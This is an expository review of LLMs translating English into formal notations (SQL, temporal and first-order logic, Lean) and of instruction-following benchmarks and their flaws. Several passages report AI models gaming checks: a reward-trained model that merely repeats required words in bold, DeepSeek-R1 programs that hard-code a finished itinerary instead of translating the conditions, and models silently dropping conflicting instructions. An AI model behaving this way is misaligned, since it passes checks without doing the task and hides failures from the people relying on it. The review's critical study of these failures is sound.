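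Networks can also learn other meaning notations. In *Evaluation of Finetuned Large Language Models in Abstract Meaning Representation Parsing*, Ho (2025) finetuned several small LLMs on a simpler kind of graph. The best reached a Smatch of 0.804, level with one specialized parser, though another specialized parser had reached 0.854.

The same contrast between prompting and training appears with syntax trees, which show how words group into phrases but not what they mean. *Self-Correction Makes LLMs Better Parsers* (Zhang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4 with the Berkeley parser, a neural network trained on a large treebank. With five examples in its prompt, GPT-4 scored an F1 of 73.4, while the Berkeley parser scored 95.8. GPT-4's trees tended to be too flat, with too many words directly under one phrase. LLMs sometimes changed the sentence, for example by adding "really".

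Zhang and colleagues attribute the gap to GPT-4's missing knowledge of the treebank's rules. They had software flag any grouping in GPT-4's tree that never occurs in the treebank, find similar groupings that do, and show GPT-4 examples of those. GPT-4 scored 83.5 with these examples, compared with 75.2 with random ones. Unfamiliar conventions explain a good part of the gap, but 12 points remained. GPT-4 is now far behind the best models, and both systems compared were neural networks, so the result is not evidence against neural networks in general. It shows that a few examples are a poor way to teach a model a large set of conventions.

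### Commands to robots

Robots make a test closer to the billing system, because the formal language is small and each command has a practical purpose. Huo, Gnanasambandam and Zhang (2026), in *Precise Robot Command Understanding Using Grammar-Constrained Large Language Models*, used a set of 656 commands to robots. The correct answer for each names one or more actions, such as Bringing, and fills in details such as what to bring and where. They used 90% of the commands for training and tested four systems on the other 66:

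| System | Usable output | Exactly right |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (8 billion parameters), prompt only | 2 (3.03%) | 0 |
| Llama 3 trained on the commands | 49 (74.24%) | 24 (36.4%) |
| Hand-written grammar | 47 (71.21%) | 14 (21.21%) |
| Hybrid | 50 (75.76%) | 32 (48.48%) |

In the hybrid, the trained Llama first interprets the command. A grammar then converts the result to standard names and checks it. If the check fails, the software prompts Llama again.

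The model's score of zero in the first row is another case of unfamiliar notation. The prompt seems to have included little beyond the command and a statement that the model was a helpful robotics assistant, so the model could hardly have produced the correct action names. After training, the same model did better than the grammar.

Polite requests and questions could lead Llama to treat a command as conversation, while the grammar failed on words its rules didn't cover. Huo and colleagues say that rules written for one kind of sentence worked better on their own, and that merging them all into one grammar made commands ambiguous. Hand-written grammars have long had this problem with ambiguity. The researchers wrote the study's small grammar themselves, so its score is weak evidence of what a team of linguists could achieve.

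The hybrid's lead over the trained model is only eight commands, and a different random sample of 66 could change it. Huo and colleagues also report that the hybrid's answers overlapped with the correct ones by 88% on average. That figure must leave out the 16 commands with no usable output, because counting them as zero would keep the average below 76%. The hybrid was exactly right on fewer than half the commands, which isn't reliable enough for a factory robot.

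Some of the test's reference answers may also be wrong. For "take the laptop and the book on the table on the couch", the example answer in Huo and colleagues' paper has the robot bring the laptop to the couch but doesn't mention the book. If the test contains many answers like this, a system could lose points for understanding the command correctly.

*On Evaluating LLM Integration into Robotic Architectures* (Sarathy, Fawn and colleagues) compares two ways of using an LLM with a robot that already had a categorial-grammar parser. In one, the LLM replaces the parser and writes the formal command. In the other, the LLM only rewrites messy speech as simple English, which the existing parser then turns into the formal command. The speech could be very messy, as in "Can you… um please get mug, no, I mean class… on that table", where the speech recognizer has turned "glass" into "class".

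Sarathy and colleagues began with 300 plain commands and statements, for which the robot's own parser produced correct answers. GPT-4 then generated variations on each, including polite, casual and stumbling ones. The researchers trained two small Llama 2 models on more than 22,000 of these variations and tested them on about 2,000 others. They expected rewriting to do at least as well as replacing the parser, and it would also let people inspect the grammar.

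Rewriting did much worse. The table shows the results for the larger model, with a list of the robot's actions in its prompt:

| | LLM replaces the parser | LLM rewrites, parser parses |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar actions: right action | 97.8% | 72.7% |
| Familiar actions: objects linked correctly | 94.3% | 70.4% |
| New actions: right action | 22.9% | 0% |
| New actions: objects linked correctly | 2.8% | 0% |

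The parser accepted only 74% of the rewritten sentences, but it linked the objects correctly in about 95% of those it accepted. Nearly all the loss on familiar actions therefore came from rejected sentences. The LLM's "simple English" was often still too complex for the grammar. People learning to write in a controlled natural language have the same difficulty.

The bottom half of the table shows results for actions that were missing from the training data. A programmer can add a new action to a grammar by writing a dictionary entry, and plain commands that use the new word should then parse. But the entry doesn't help if the LLM in front of the parser never passes the new word on, which is probably what happened here. The LLM that replaced the parser did little better, even though its prompt listed the new actions. A current LLM might well use such a list properly, since Llama 2 is several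 generations old and these models were trained on a fixed set of actions. For these models, though, high scores on familiar actions did not predict how they would handle new ones.

### Language models as grammar writers

An LLM could also help a grammar-based parser by writing its rules. Coppola has proposed that LLMs draft grammars while people review them. In *How Useful are LLMs for Grammar Engineering?*, Lam (2026) tested whether OpenAI's GPT-5.4 can write working rules in Lexical Functional Grammar, a formalism linguists have used to build large grammars of many languages.

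Lam used 50 test sentences in Cantonese and their English equivalents. Every prompt to GPT-5.4 included a sentence and, as an example, a toy grammar of English. Some prompts also included the structure that a parser should produce for the sentence, with the subject, the object and so on already identified. Lam then rated the grammars that GPT-5.4 wrote by the share of their rules that were formally correct and by the quality of the structures they produced, on a scale from 1 (bad) to 4 (excellent).

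| GPT-5.4 writes a grammar from | English: correct rules | English: quality | Cantonese: correct rules | Cantonese: quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence | 91% | 2.54 | 84% | 2.26 |
| One target structure | 92% | 2.88 | 90% | 2.88 |
| Three sentences | 91% | 2.40 | 86% | 2.00 |
| Three target structures | 94% | 2.70 | 88% | 2.50 |

Although 84% of the rules were good, the grammars were often flawed. The Cantonese grammars for single sentences had about 16 rules each, so an average grammar contained two or three bad ones, and one bad rule can spoil a parse. Even a grammar with no formal errors can fail if its rules don't work together. For example, a verb's dictionary entry might require an object that no phrase rule supplies. Lam found that the models had more trouble getting rules to work together than using the notation, which is the opposite of the likely explanation for Dan's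 results.

The models also tended to miss generalizations. In Cantonese, a speaker can move the object of "The farmer cut the tree down" in front of the verb by adding the word *zoeng*. Lam's own grammar handles this with one rule for transitive verbs in general. Neither GPT-5.4 nor an older OpenAI model used such a rule effectively. A grammar without one has to treat each verb separately, so it loses the main advantage a grammar has over a list of examples.

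Lam recommends that an LLM draft the structures, a linguist correct them, the LLM write a grammar from the corrected structures, and the linguist refine it. The table supports this approach, since GPT-5.4 did better in both languages when given correct structures than when given only sentences. This process could reduce the labor that has limited formal grammars, but it still needs a linguist at two of the four steps.

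The experiment probably understates what LLMs can do, because the models had to write each grammar in one attempt. A programmer would run the grammar, see which sentences fail and fix the rules, and an LLM with access to the parser could do the same. Lam did not test this. Such access would help most with sentences that get no parse, since the software reports those failures. If a new rule gives an old sentence an extra, wrong reading, the software reports no error, so somebody has to notice it.

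## Benchmarks of translation from English into queries, logic and proofs

LLM training data contains far more SQL and Python than Minimal Recursion Semantics, so unfamiliar notation should be less of a problem when an LLM generates a database query or a program. The LLM still replaces the parser, and ordinary software runs or checks its output.

### How a wrong query can pass

*Text-to-SQL* is the translation of English questions into SQL. Its benchmarks usually measure *execution accuracy*. To do this, testers run the model's query and a human-written reference query, then compare the results rather than the wording, because correct queries can look quite different. On BIRD, one of the main benchmarks, a query counts as correct if it returns the same set of rows as the reference (*ReToolSQL*, 2026).

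But two queries can agree on one database and disagree on the next. Suppose that the owner of the small business wants to remind customers whose invoices are more than 30 days past due. Today is 1 June, and the test database contains four invoices:

| Customer | Issued | Due | Paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahmed | 10 January | 9 February | no |
| Ahmed | 20 January | 19 February | no |
| Baker | 20 May | 19 June | no |
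| Costa | 3 March | 2 April | 28 March |

The reference query looks for unpaid invoices that were due before 2 May, and returns Ahmed. Three wrong queries would pass the test:

| Mistake in the query | Rows it returns | Same set as the reference? |
|---|---|---|
| Counts from `issued_on` instead of `due_on` | Ahmed | Yes |
| Leaves out `DISTINCT` | Ahmed, Ahmed | Yes, because a set ignores repeats |
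| Asks only for the customer named Ahmed | Ahmed | Yes |

Better test data would catch two of these. If Diaz had an unpaid invoice issued on 15 April and due on 15 May, the query with `issued_on` would wrongly return Diaz. A second customer with a long-overdue invoice would expose the query that selects Ahmed by name. But no data would expose the missing `DISTINCT` if the testers compare results as sets.

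A wrong query can return the right result on a benchmark's data. Jin and Zhu (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, corrected a sample of 100 BIRD questions and had to change the data for six of them for this reason. One question asked which driver had the slowest third lap at the French Grand Prix. The database stores lap times as text, and "11:00.365" comes before "2:05.000" in alphabetical order, so a query that sorts the text would rank an eleven-minute lap as faster than a two-minute one. Such a query still gave the right answer on the original data, so Jin and Zhu added an eleven-minute lap to expose the mistake.

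### Clean databases and real ones

The benchmark Spider 1.0, from 2018, uses fairly small and tidy databases. BIRD, from 2023, has 12,751 questions about 95 larger databases, whose values keep the messy formats of their original sources. Many questions come with a hint about the subject, such as which type of account qualifies for a loan. In the billing example, the hint would be that "older" counts from the due date. These hints raise scores considerably. On the leaderboard in BIRD's *A Big Bench for Large-Scale Database Grounded Text-to-SQLs*, a system from IBM scored 67.86% with them and 57.13% without.

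Google Cloud reports 76.13% on BIRD for a single model with little extra software around it. By 2026 the best complete system, AskData with GPT-4o, had reached 81.95%, compared with 92.96% for a group of data engineers and database students.

Large companies' databases are harder. XLANG Lab's *Spider 2.0* takes its problems from business use, often with databases of more than 1,000 columns and queries over 100 lines long. When the benchmark came out in late 2024, GPT-4o solved 10.1% of the problems, compared with 86.6% on Spider 1.0. CodeS-15B, which scored 60.37% on BIRD, solved none of the 547 tasks in Spider 2.0-Snow, a version of the benchmark.

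That gap has closed quickly. By the end of May 2026, the top score on Spider 2.0-Snow was 90.31%. Much of the improvement came from the software around the models, as these scores for the same models show:

| Model | With XLANG Lab's basic agent | With another team's software |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 25.78% | 61.43% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 10.55% | 63.80% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 8.78% | 38.03% |
| o1-preview | 23.58% | 31.26% |

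Software of this kind may pick out the relevant tables, run draft queries, and choose among several candidates. The system in *ReToolSQL* gives the model each column's meaning and some typical values.

Newer models on their own still score below the best systems. Interfaze's *Spider-2.0-Lite* lists Claude Sonnet 5 at 50.6% on a related set of 547 tasks. Interfaze sells the model at the top of that table, so its ranking deserves some suspicion, but the other scores are also far below 90%. A small business's database, with one table of customers and one of invoices, is much closer to those in Spider 1.0, where even GPT-4o did well.

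### Errors in the reference answers

All these scores assume that the reference queries are right. Jin and Zhu had an LLM-based tool flag suspicious examples and SQL experts judge each one. They found errors in 263 of 498 examples (52.8%) from BIRD's Mini-Dev set, and in 76 of the 121 Spider 2.0-Snow examples with public reference queries (62.8%). Some of the mistakes are easy to understand without knowing SQL:

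| What the question asks about | What the reference query does |
|---|---|
| Weather near latitude 26.75, longitude 51.5 | Swaps latitude and longitude |
| School enrollment in grades 1 to 12 | Includes kindergarten |
| A patient's age | Subtracts the year of birth from the current year, ignoring whether the birthday has passed |
| Utility patents | Includes other kinds of patent |

Jin and Zhu's count of 263 errors on BIRD includes 78 questions with several reasonable readings, so not every error is a wrong query. But in their sample of 100 BIRD questions, 41 needed a change to the SQL.

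A correct translation can be marked wrong if the reference query is wrong. In the small database above, the correct answer to "How many customers have an overdue invoice?" is one. A query that counts rows without `DISTINCT` returns two, because Ahmed has two invoices. At least five of the BIRD reference queries in the sample had this mistake. The CHESS system lost credit for counting correctly, and CodeS-15B got credit on two of the questions for making the same mistake as the annotators.

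Jin and Zhu then rescored 16 systems on the corrected sample. CHESS rose from 62% to 81%, and from seventh place to a tie for first. The previous leader fell to seventh. The old and new rankings had a correlation of only 0.32, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation. Each of the 100 questions is worth one percentage point, so systems with similar scores could easily swap places, but that can't explain CHESS's gain of 19 points.

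People could hardly match BIRD's reference answers 93% of the time if half of those answers were wrong in ways that changed the result. Perhaps many of the errors don't change the rows returned, or the hidden test set has fewer errors than the set Jin and Zhu examined. Either way, *How far do on-premises open LLMs get on Text-to-SQL?* (2026) rightly warns against reading absolute BIRD scores too precisely.

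The 90.31% score on Spider 2.0-Snow needs similar caution. XLANG Lab revised the benchmark's reference queries in October 2025, after Jin and Zhu had copied them, so the current ones may be better. But the expected results have been public since December 2024, and developers can tune their systems to match them, including any mistakes. In the version that Jin and Zhu audited, a system could pass seven of the questions only by deleting quotation marks, with no instruction in the questions to do so. A high score is good evidence that a system can navigate a large database, but weaker evidence that it answers nine out of ten new questions correctly.

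### English to temporal logic

Logic allows a stricter test than running queries on one database, where two different queries can happen to return the same result. Two formulas are *logically equivalent* if they are true in exactly the same situations, and for many kinds of logic, software can check this for all situations at once.

Linear temporal logic is a language for rules about time, which security tools use to state policies about logins and access. It has operators such as G ("at every moment from now on") and F ("now or at some later moment"). Here are two attempts at "Whenever an invoice is overdue, a reminder follows":

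```
G ( Overdue → F Reminded )
( G Overdue ) → F Reminded
```

The first formula is right. The second requires a reminder only if the invoice is overdue at every moment. Suppose an invoice isn't overdue today, becomes overdue next week, and gets paid the week after without any reminder. This breaks the first formula but satisfies the second. A checker finds the difference by testing whether each formula follows from the other. The second follows from the first, but not the other way round.

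*Syntax Is Easy, Semantics Is Hard* (Danso, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) tested seven LLMs from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on 447 English requirements, 306 from a collection of deliberately tricky ones and 141 from textbooks. The prompts gave the names of the basic statements, such as `Overdue`, because a checker would treat `Late` and `Overdue` as unrelated.

On average, 24.37% of the models' formulas were equivalent to the reference. Only about half were even well-formed, so the average partly reflects trouble with the notation. Models did much better when they built the formula out of Python objects, which ordinary software then converted to logic. A Claude Sonnet model got the best result with this method, 72.13%. Python is more familiar to LLMs, and the objects also rule out many malformed formulas.

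Most of the remaining errors were in the scope of the time operators, as in the second formula above. A grammar with explicit rules for combining meanings should prevent these errors, provided the parse is correct.

Danso and colleagues also tested a newer model, Claude 4.5, on 56 security requirements. With the basic statements supplied, it got at most 59.38% right, after revising its own first answers. The researchers excluded formulas that were malformed or used the wrong basic statements, which seems to have removed 24 of the 56, since 59.38% corresponds to 19 out of 32. Counting those 24 as failures would lower the score to 34%.

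All these models are well behind the best current ones, and the requirements were short. The test also compared each formula with one person's reading of the sentence, and Danso and colleagues point out that even experts find temporal logic hard to write. The scores probably understate what a 2026 model can do, but someone would still need to check a security policy that is right 60% or even 90% of the time.

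### English to first-order logic

The reminder formula with ∀ and ∃ is in *first-order logic*. *NL2LOGIC* (Putra, Basuki and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that translates English into this logic much as a grammar would, except that an LLM makes the decisions. Given "Every customer who owes money receives a reminder", the system would first identify "every" as the outermost part, then rewrite the rest as simpler sentences about x and translate those in the same way. Conventional software assembles the pieces into a formula.

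Putra and colleagues tested this on 13 small open models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters. They had an automated reasoner use the translated sentences to decide whether a claim was true, false or uncertain, rather than comparing the formulas with references.

With most models, at least 90% of the formulas were well-formed, and the best reached 99%. But accuracy on FOLIO, a set of reasoning problems, was only between 26% and 40%, and guessing among three equally common labels would give 33%. For the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, an older method based on constrained decoding produced fewer well-formed formulas (81% against 99%) but more correct answers (61% against 40%).

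The scoring may even give credit for some bad translations. The reasoner answers "uncertain" whenever it can prove neither the claim nor its opposite. Because the system translates one sentence at a time, it may use `Father` for "John is the father of Alice" and `Parent` for "John is the parent of Alice", with nothing to connect the two symbols. The reasoner then answers "uncertain", which is wrong here but would be marked correct on any problem whose right answer is "uncertain". A translator whose formulas never connected would still get about a third of the answers right.

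Performance depended heavily on the kind of English. When Putra and colleagues put their translator into an existing reasoning system, the same Gemma model got 90% right on ProofWriter, which consists of simple sentences generated by a program, and 41% on FOLIO. Controlled natural languages make use of this difference by restricting English to sentences that are easier to translate. Some of the errors on harder sentences were basic. The system sometimes read "Alice is not a student and does not like coffee" as denying only that Alice is both a student and a coffee drinker. It could also get stuck in an endless loop on "John is unable to walk", which it rewrote as "John is not unable to walk" and then tried to translate again.

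### Writing a program or solving the problem directly

If translation is this error-prone, an LLM might do better by solving the problem directly. *A Reality Check of Language Models as Formalizers on Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (Amonkar, Kayan et al., 2025) compared the two approaches on 100 examples each of scheduling a meeting, planning a trip, arranging to see several friends in one day, and solving logic puzzles. The LLM acted as an interpreter when it gave the answer itself, and as a translator when it wrote a program to find it. It wrote these programs either in ordinary Python or using Z3, a solver that takes a list of conditions and searches for values that meet them.

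In theory, writing the program should be easier than solving the problem directly. If ten appointments can each go in one of eight slots, there are more than a billion possible schedules, but the conditions may fit on one page. The model only has to translate the conditions into formal language, and the software searches for a schedule that meets them.

Even so, the programs did worse in 15 of the 24 combinations of model and problem type (the counts in the body of the paper total 16). The six models included GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, and they could revise a program up to five times if it crashed or found no solution. Accuracy also fell steeply on problems with more conditions. In 10 of the 12 combinations that Amonkar and colleagues checked for this, the models' Python programs solved the most complex problems less than half as often as the simplest.

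Copying errors can explain that drop, but searching can't if the software does the search. Copying errors add up, just as wrong predicates do in an MRS graph. A model that writes each condition with 97% accuracy gets every condition right in 74% of problems with 10 conditions, but in only 40% of those with 30. The errors that Amonkar and colleagues read fit this explanation. For Qwen3, one of the models, 95% of the errors in meaning came from a wrongly written condition, such as making someone available from 9:00 to 16:00 instead of 9:00 to 18:00. The program then runs without an error message but produces a schedule that doesn't work.

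DeepSeek-R1 sometimes worked out a trip in its chain of thought and then wrote a program that only printed the finished itinerary, like the query that names Ahmed. Such a program isn't a translation, because it contains none of the traveler's conditions. The itinerary may be correct, but nobody can check from the program how the model understood those conditions, and the program will print the same itinerary if the dates change.

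Amonkar and colleagues read 160 of the models' chains of thought to see how common this behavior was. Fewer than half of DeepSeek-R1's chains and fewer than three quarters of Qwen3's were mainly about writing code. In the others, the model was at least partly solving the problem itself, though it often still wrote a genuine program afterward. The prompt may have encouraged this, because it included an instruction to work out a solution method before writing the script. Hard-coding the answer also carried no penalty, since each program had to solve only one problem.

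For a single trip, then, asking the model for the itinerary may well be the better choice, especially since a traveler can check it against the conditions. The owner's reminder instruction, however, has to work every morning on new invoices, so a program that gets today's list right by naming today's customers would fail on later days. Testing a program on several databases, including some the model hasn't seen, would catch this.

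### Proofs that a computer checks

Although LLMs have difficulty with short formulas, AI systems wrote long proofs in 2026 in Lean, a programming language in which software can check every step of a proof. In early November, a system built by the startup Physical Superintelligence on a non-public Anthropic model proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem about quantum computers. It found the proof on the third day of a run, according to *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (The Quantum Insider, November 2026). Scott Aaronson, one of the two researchers who posed the problem, writes in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (November 2026) that Lean has certified the proof and that human experts have gone through and understood it.

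LLMs can evidently write long passages of exact formal language. If a neural network's output passes a checker that rejects even one invalid step, then neural networks are not inherently too imprecise for formal work.

But a model gets far more feedback when writing a proof than when translating. Lean reports an error when a step fails, so the model can keep trying alternatives within its budget. If a model writes `issued_on` instead of `due_on`, the database reports no error, and more attempts help only if there is a way to identify the correct ones.

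Lean's guarantee also has a limit. It certifies that the proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the formal statement means what its author intended. Take the sentence "The balance on an invoice is never negative", where the balance is the amount billed minus the amount paid. Here is a formal version, with a proof that Lean accepts:

```lean
theorem balance_never_negative (billed paid : Nat) :
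    billed - paid ≥ 0 := Nat.zero_le _
```

The English sentence is false, because a customer who pays 120 dollars on a 100-dollar invoice has a balance of −20 dollars. But `Nat` is Lean's type for the natural numbers, which have no negatives, so Lean defines 100 − 120 as 0. The theorem is true because of that convention, and proving it establishes nothing about overpayments. With `Int`, which includes negative numbers, the statement would be false and no proof would pass.

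Contradictory assumptions cause a similar problem. If a theorem assumes the impossible rule about discounts five points above the average, it can be proved with any conclusion, including that every invoice has been paid.

People have to check the statement, but this is much less work than checking the proof. The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture is roughly that if a low-degree polynomial always stays between 0 and 1 on inputs of +1 and −1, and its value varies noticeably, then at least one input has a noticeable influence on it. An expert has to read the formal version of that sentence and the definitions behind it, such as the one for "influence". Lean can check the thousands of steps in a long proof.

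Mathematicians can also test a definition by proving simple facts that should follow from it. For example, trying to prove that the balance is −20 after a 20-dollar overpayment would immediately reveal the mistake with `Nat`. They can rule out contradictory assumptions by constructing an example that satisfies all of them. Two people can also formalize the same sentence independently and then try to prove in Lean that their versions are equivalent, although both may have misread the English in the same way.

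Competitions avoid part of the problem by fixing the formal statement in advance. The Aggregate Digest, a newsletter, describes a Lean leaderboard that counts solutions to hard problems only if they pass an automated comparator. Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, led it with a score of 92.0. A comparator can detect that a system has swapped the theorem for an easier one, but someone still has to write the original statement correctly.

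Mathematicians had agreed on a precise form of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture before any AI system tried to prove it, but nobody has agreed on one for a request like "every customer with an unpaid invoice older than 30 days".

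## Benchmarks of following instructions without translating them

When an LLM carries out an English instruction directly, there is no query or formula to compare with a reference, so testers have to judge the output. Human graders are slow and expensive, and a second LLM makes grading mistakes. The most widely used benchmarks therefore contain only instructions whose results a short program can check.

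### Requirements that a program can check

IFEval, from 2023, has about 500 prompts and 25 types of requirement. One prompt asks for a blog post of at least 400 words on getting a good night's sleep, and a program counts the words.

The benchmark soon became too easy. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, note that many models scored above 80%, including some with only 2 billion parameters. They argue that most models had learned the 25 types of requirement rather than the general skill. Their own benchmark, IFBench, adds 58 new types to unpublished requests from real chatbot users, making 300 prompts in all. One type requires each sentence to be longer than the last by a fixed number of words. Applied to the billing example, it could look like this:

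> Write a reminder about an unpaid invoice. Each sentence must have exactly two more words than the one before.

This answer passes, with sentences of four, six and eight words:

> Your invoice is overdue. Please pay it by this Friday. Call our office if you have any questions.

Once a program has split the answer into sentences, the check takes two lines of Python:

```python
lengths = [len(s.split()) for s in sentences]
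passed = all(b - a == 2 for a, b in zip(lengths, lengths[1:]))
```

If the model began with "Here is your reminder:", the answer would fail under strict scoring. IFBench also has a loose score, which ignores extra first or last lines and some formatting.

In mid-2025, leading models such as Claude 4 Sonnet scored below 50% on IFBench. Grok 4.3 now has the highest score in Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark*, 83.3%, which means it fails about one prompt in six. Grok 4.20 and MiniMax-M3 follow with 82.9% each. However, many of the requirements are odd ones that a billing office would not need, such as using only words whose length is a prime number.

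The two lines of Python above would pass any three sentences of the right lengths, whatever their topic. Models can learn to exploit this in training. Pyatkin and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model by rewarding it for passing the checking programs, which raised its IFEval score from 81.1 to 92.2 and its IFBench score from 25.5 to 44.6. But its score on a test of general helpfulness fell from 33.5 to 21.3. In one example of this kind of over-training, the prompt asks what discount would maximize a flower shop's profit, and requires certain words, a minimum length and some highlighted text. The model's answer just repeats the required words in bold.

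Requirements can also make a model worse at the task, even without such training. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026), a review of these tests, cites an experiment by Mittal in which a requirement about the form of the answer cut one model's score on school arithmetic from 93% to 27%.

Benchmarks of this kind also leave out every instruction that a program can't check. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) compared a chatbot's behavior with its written instructions in two studies. The chatbot's behavior changed with rules that can be checked by counting, such as a limit of two sentences per reply, but it did not comply with rules about manner, such as not being too agreeable. One instruction was in only the first study's prompt and made no difference, although the studies also had different participants, so the comparison isn't clean. Still, a high IFBench score is not evidence that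 a chatbot will follow the second half of an instruction like "no more than 80 words, and be firm but polite."

### The same request in other words

A benchmark normally tests one wording of each request. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, wrote nine variants of each IFEval prompt with the help of an LLM. Three reword it, three add a harmless extra requirement, and three change a detail, such as "around 450 words" instead of "at least 400". A model gets credit only if it passes every version in the group. GPT-5 had the best results of the 46 models:

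| Versions that GPT-5 had to pass | Share of requests |
|---|---|
| The original | 95.9% |
| The original and three rewordings | 90.4% |
| The original and three with changed details | 88.7% |
| The original and three with an extra requirement | 86.5% |
| All ten | 78.4% |

If GPT-5 had passed each version 95.9% of the time and its errors had been independent, it would have passed all ten for only about 66% of requests. The actual figure is higher, so the failures are concentrated in requests that are hard in most wordings, leaving others that are easy in all of them. An owner can therefore learn how reliably the model follows an instruction by trying it in several wordings before relying on it. Asking the model how confident it is would help much less. When Dong and colleagues asked two small models to rate their chances of following a prompt, the ratings were barely better than guesses.

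The best current models are well ahead of GPT-5 and may do better. But some tiny changes made a difference. Raising a limit from "at most 600" words to "at most 610" made many answers from Qwen3-8B, a small model, fail. A grammar-based parser can reject one wording and accept another, but it wouldn't treat 600 and 610 differently.

### Many instructions at once

A real set of instructions for sending reminders might have 50 rules, covering disputed invoices, public holidays, customers with payment plans and so on. Small error rates add up here, as they do with the predicates in an MRS graph. If a model follows each rule 99% or 99.9% of the time, and its errors are independent, its chances of following all 50 are:

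```
0.99⁵⁰   ≈ 0.61
0.999⁵⁰  ≈ 0.95
```

At 99%, it breaks at least one rule in about 40% of its answers. In practice some rules are much harder than others. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) lists how often GPT-4o followed single instructions of different types. It always produced a title when asked, but wrote the right number of sentences only 73% of the time. Suppose a request combines six of these types: required words, forbidden words, a title, bullet points, a number of paragraphs and a number of sentences. With independent errors, the chance of following all six is

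```
0.98 × 0.95 × 1.00 × 0.88 × 0.87 × 0.73 ≈ 0.52
```

Dropping the number of sentences raises it to 71%. Removing one hard rule can help more than removing several easy ones.

Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, gave five models, including Claude Sonnet 5, between 10 and 160 rules at once and checked the answers with a program. With 80 rules, none of the models produced a perfect answer in 160 attempts each. A model that followed each rule 95% of the time, independently, should have produced two or three. Either the models followed rules less often than that, or they nearly always failed on a few of them. Writing the rules as a table, a list or prose didn't help.

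Rules can also conflict with one another. Anand and Chattaraj (2026), in *Instruction Stacking Collapse*, drew random sets from 22 checkable instructions and measured the share that each model followed:

| Instructions in the prompt | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96% | 96% | 96% |
| 5 | 83% | 82% | 85% |
| 16 | 62% | 54% | 26% |
| 20 | 60% | 43% | 20% |

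Some of this decline comes from the test itself, because 15 of the 231 possible pairs of instructions are impossible to satisfy together, such as "at most 50 words" and "at least 150 words". A random set of 20 instructions contains about 12 of those pairs on average, so no model could follow everything in such a set. One instruction, to write the whole answer in JSON (a strict data format), conflicts with nine others. In one of Anand and Chattaraj's examples, GPT-5-mini obeyed the JSON instruction and, for that reason alone, broke four of the other seven. Part of GPT-5-mini's low score may come from obeying the JSON instruction more often than the other models did.

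The models also failed on pairs of instructions that they could have satisfied, such as "exactly five bullet points" and "include a section on assumptions". Anand and Chattaraj estimate that about 12% of possible pairs have such conflicts, but this figure is slightly above the top of their own confidence interval, so it is best treated as rough.

If a program asks for at most 50 and at least 150 words, an LLM working as an interpreter usually drops one of the two instructions without reporting a problem. For a business, the missing warning is the worst part, because the owner finds out only by checking the result. Djinnlang, a language in which an LLM must prove that some output meets all the conditions, would reject the program.

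Anand and Chattaraj had an LLM rewrite each set of instructions before use, grouping related ones and stating which takes priority in a conflict. This raised GPT-5-mini's score by 11 points but made no clear difference to Claude Sonnet 4.6's. In *Measuring What a Specification Determines* (2026), moving a rule within a document, without rewording it, raised compliance from 23% to 42%. Compliance was lower when the rule appeared in both places than when it appeared only in the better one. Nearly all of this effect came from one of the systems tested, so the result doesn't support general advice on where to put a rule. But it shows that two documents with the same content can have different effects, which a language with defined semantics is meant to prevent.

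Kutomanov measured how many rules a model can follow, using rules that can't conflict. Each one replaces a particular word in a meaningless text with another. Under easy conditions, GPT-4o mini could handle about 37 or 38 such rules while making 95% of the replacements correctly. When every word in the text needed replacing, it could handle only 18 or 19. GPT-4o mini is an old, small model, and newer ones surely have a higher limit, but a few lines of Python could apply thousands of these rules without a mistake.

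The owner might ask a second LLM to check the first one's work against the full list, but long lists cause problems for checkers too. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) gave LLMs the 57 rules of an OpenAI policy and found that they reported fewer violations of a rule when they saw the whole list than when they saw that rule alone. This suggests that they missed violations when they saw the whole list, though they could have been too strict with single rules instead. According to Kutomanov, *When Instructions Multiply* also found an LLM to be more lenient than a program when both graded answers to prompts with ten instructions. The LLM judged that 65.7% of the answers followed all ten, while the program found that 21.3% did. Checking one rule at a time is probably safer, though it takes 57 calls instead of one.

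### Instructions that have to last

In a conversation, the model also has to keep following instructions from much earlier. Multi-IF, a benchmark from 2024, adds a requirement at each of three turns and keeps the earlier ones in force. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 87.7% on the first turn and 70.7% on the third. Some of that drop would probably have happened even if one prompt had contained all the requirements, because their number grew with each turn.

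A newer benchmark separates the two causes. Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026), in *SEQUOR*, simulated conversations of 50 turns, with requirements taken from real users, such as avoiding all pronouns. They tested ten open-weight models and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, which did best. The accuracy lost between the first and last turns was:

| Requirements | Average of all models | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite |
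|---|---|---|
| One, given at the start | 26% | up to 12% |
| Three, given at the start | 38% | 25% |
| One at the start, two more added later | 63% | 40% |

The first row shows that conversation length matters by itself, since the number of requirements stays at one. The losses in the last two rows aren't directly comparable, because a model given one requirement at the start begins with a higher score. However, models that started with one requirement did worse after receiving all three than models given all three together.

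Canaverde and colleagues used an LLM judge that wrongly rejected more than a tenth of the answers written to satisfy a requirement. The absolute scores are therefore probably too low, but the judge's errors don't explain why scores fell as the conversation went on.

Models seem to lose track of old instructions more than they lose the ability to follow them. In SEQUOR, accuracy returned to its original level whenever a new requirement replaced the old one. Kutomanov describes an earlier test, MMMT-IF, in which models followed 22.3 percentage points more of the requirements on average when all of them were repeated at the end of the input. The owner of the small business can avoid most of this problem by starting a new conversation every morning with the full instructions, but a customer service chatbot can't start over in the middle of a complaint.

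### Running the same task again

A model that succeeds once may still fail tomorrow. A measure called pass^k gives the chance that all of k runs of the same task succeed. It depends on how the errors are spread across tasks, as these two imaginary models show:

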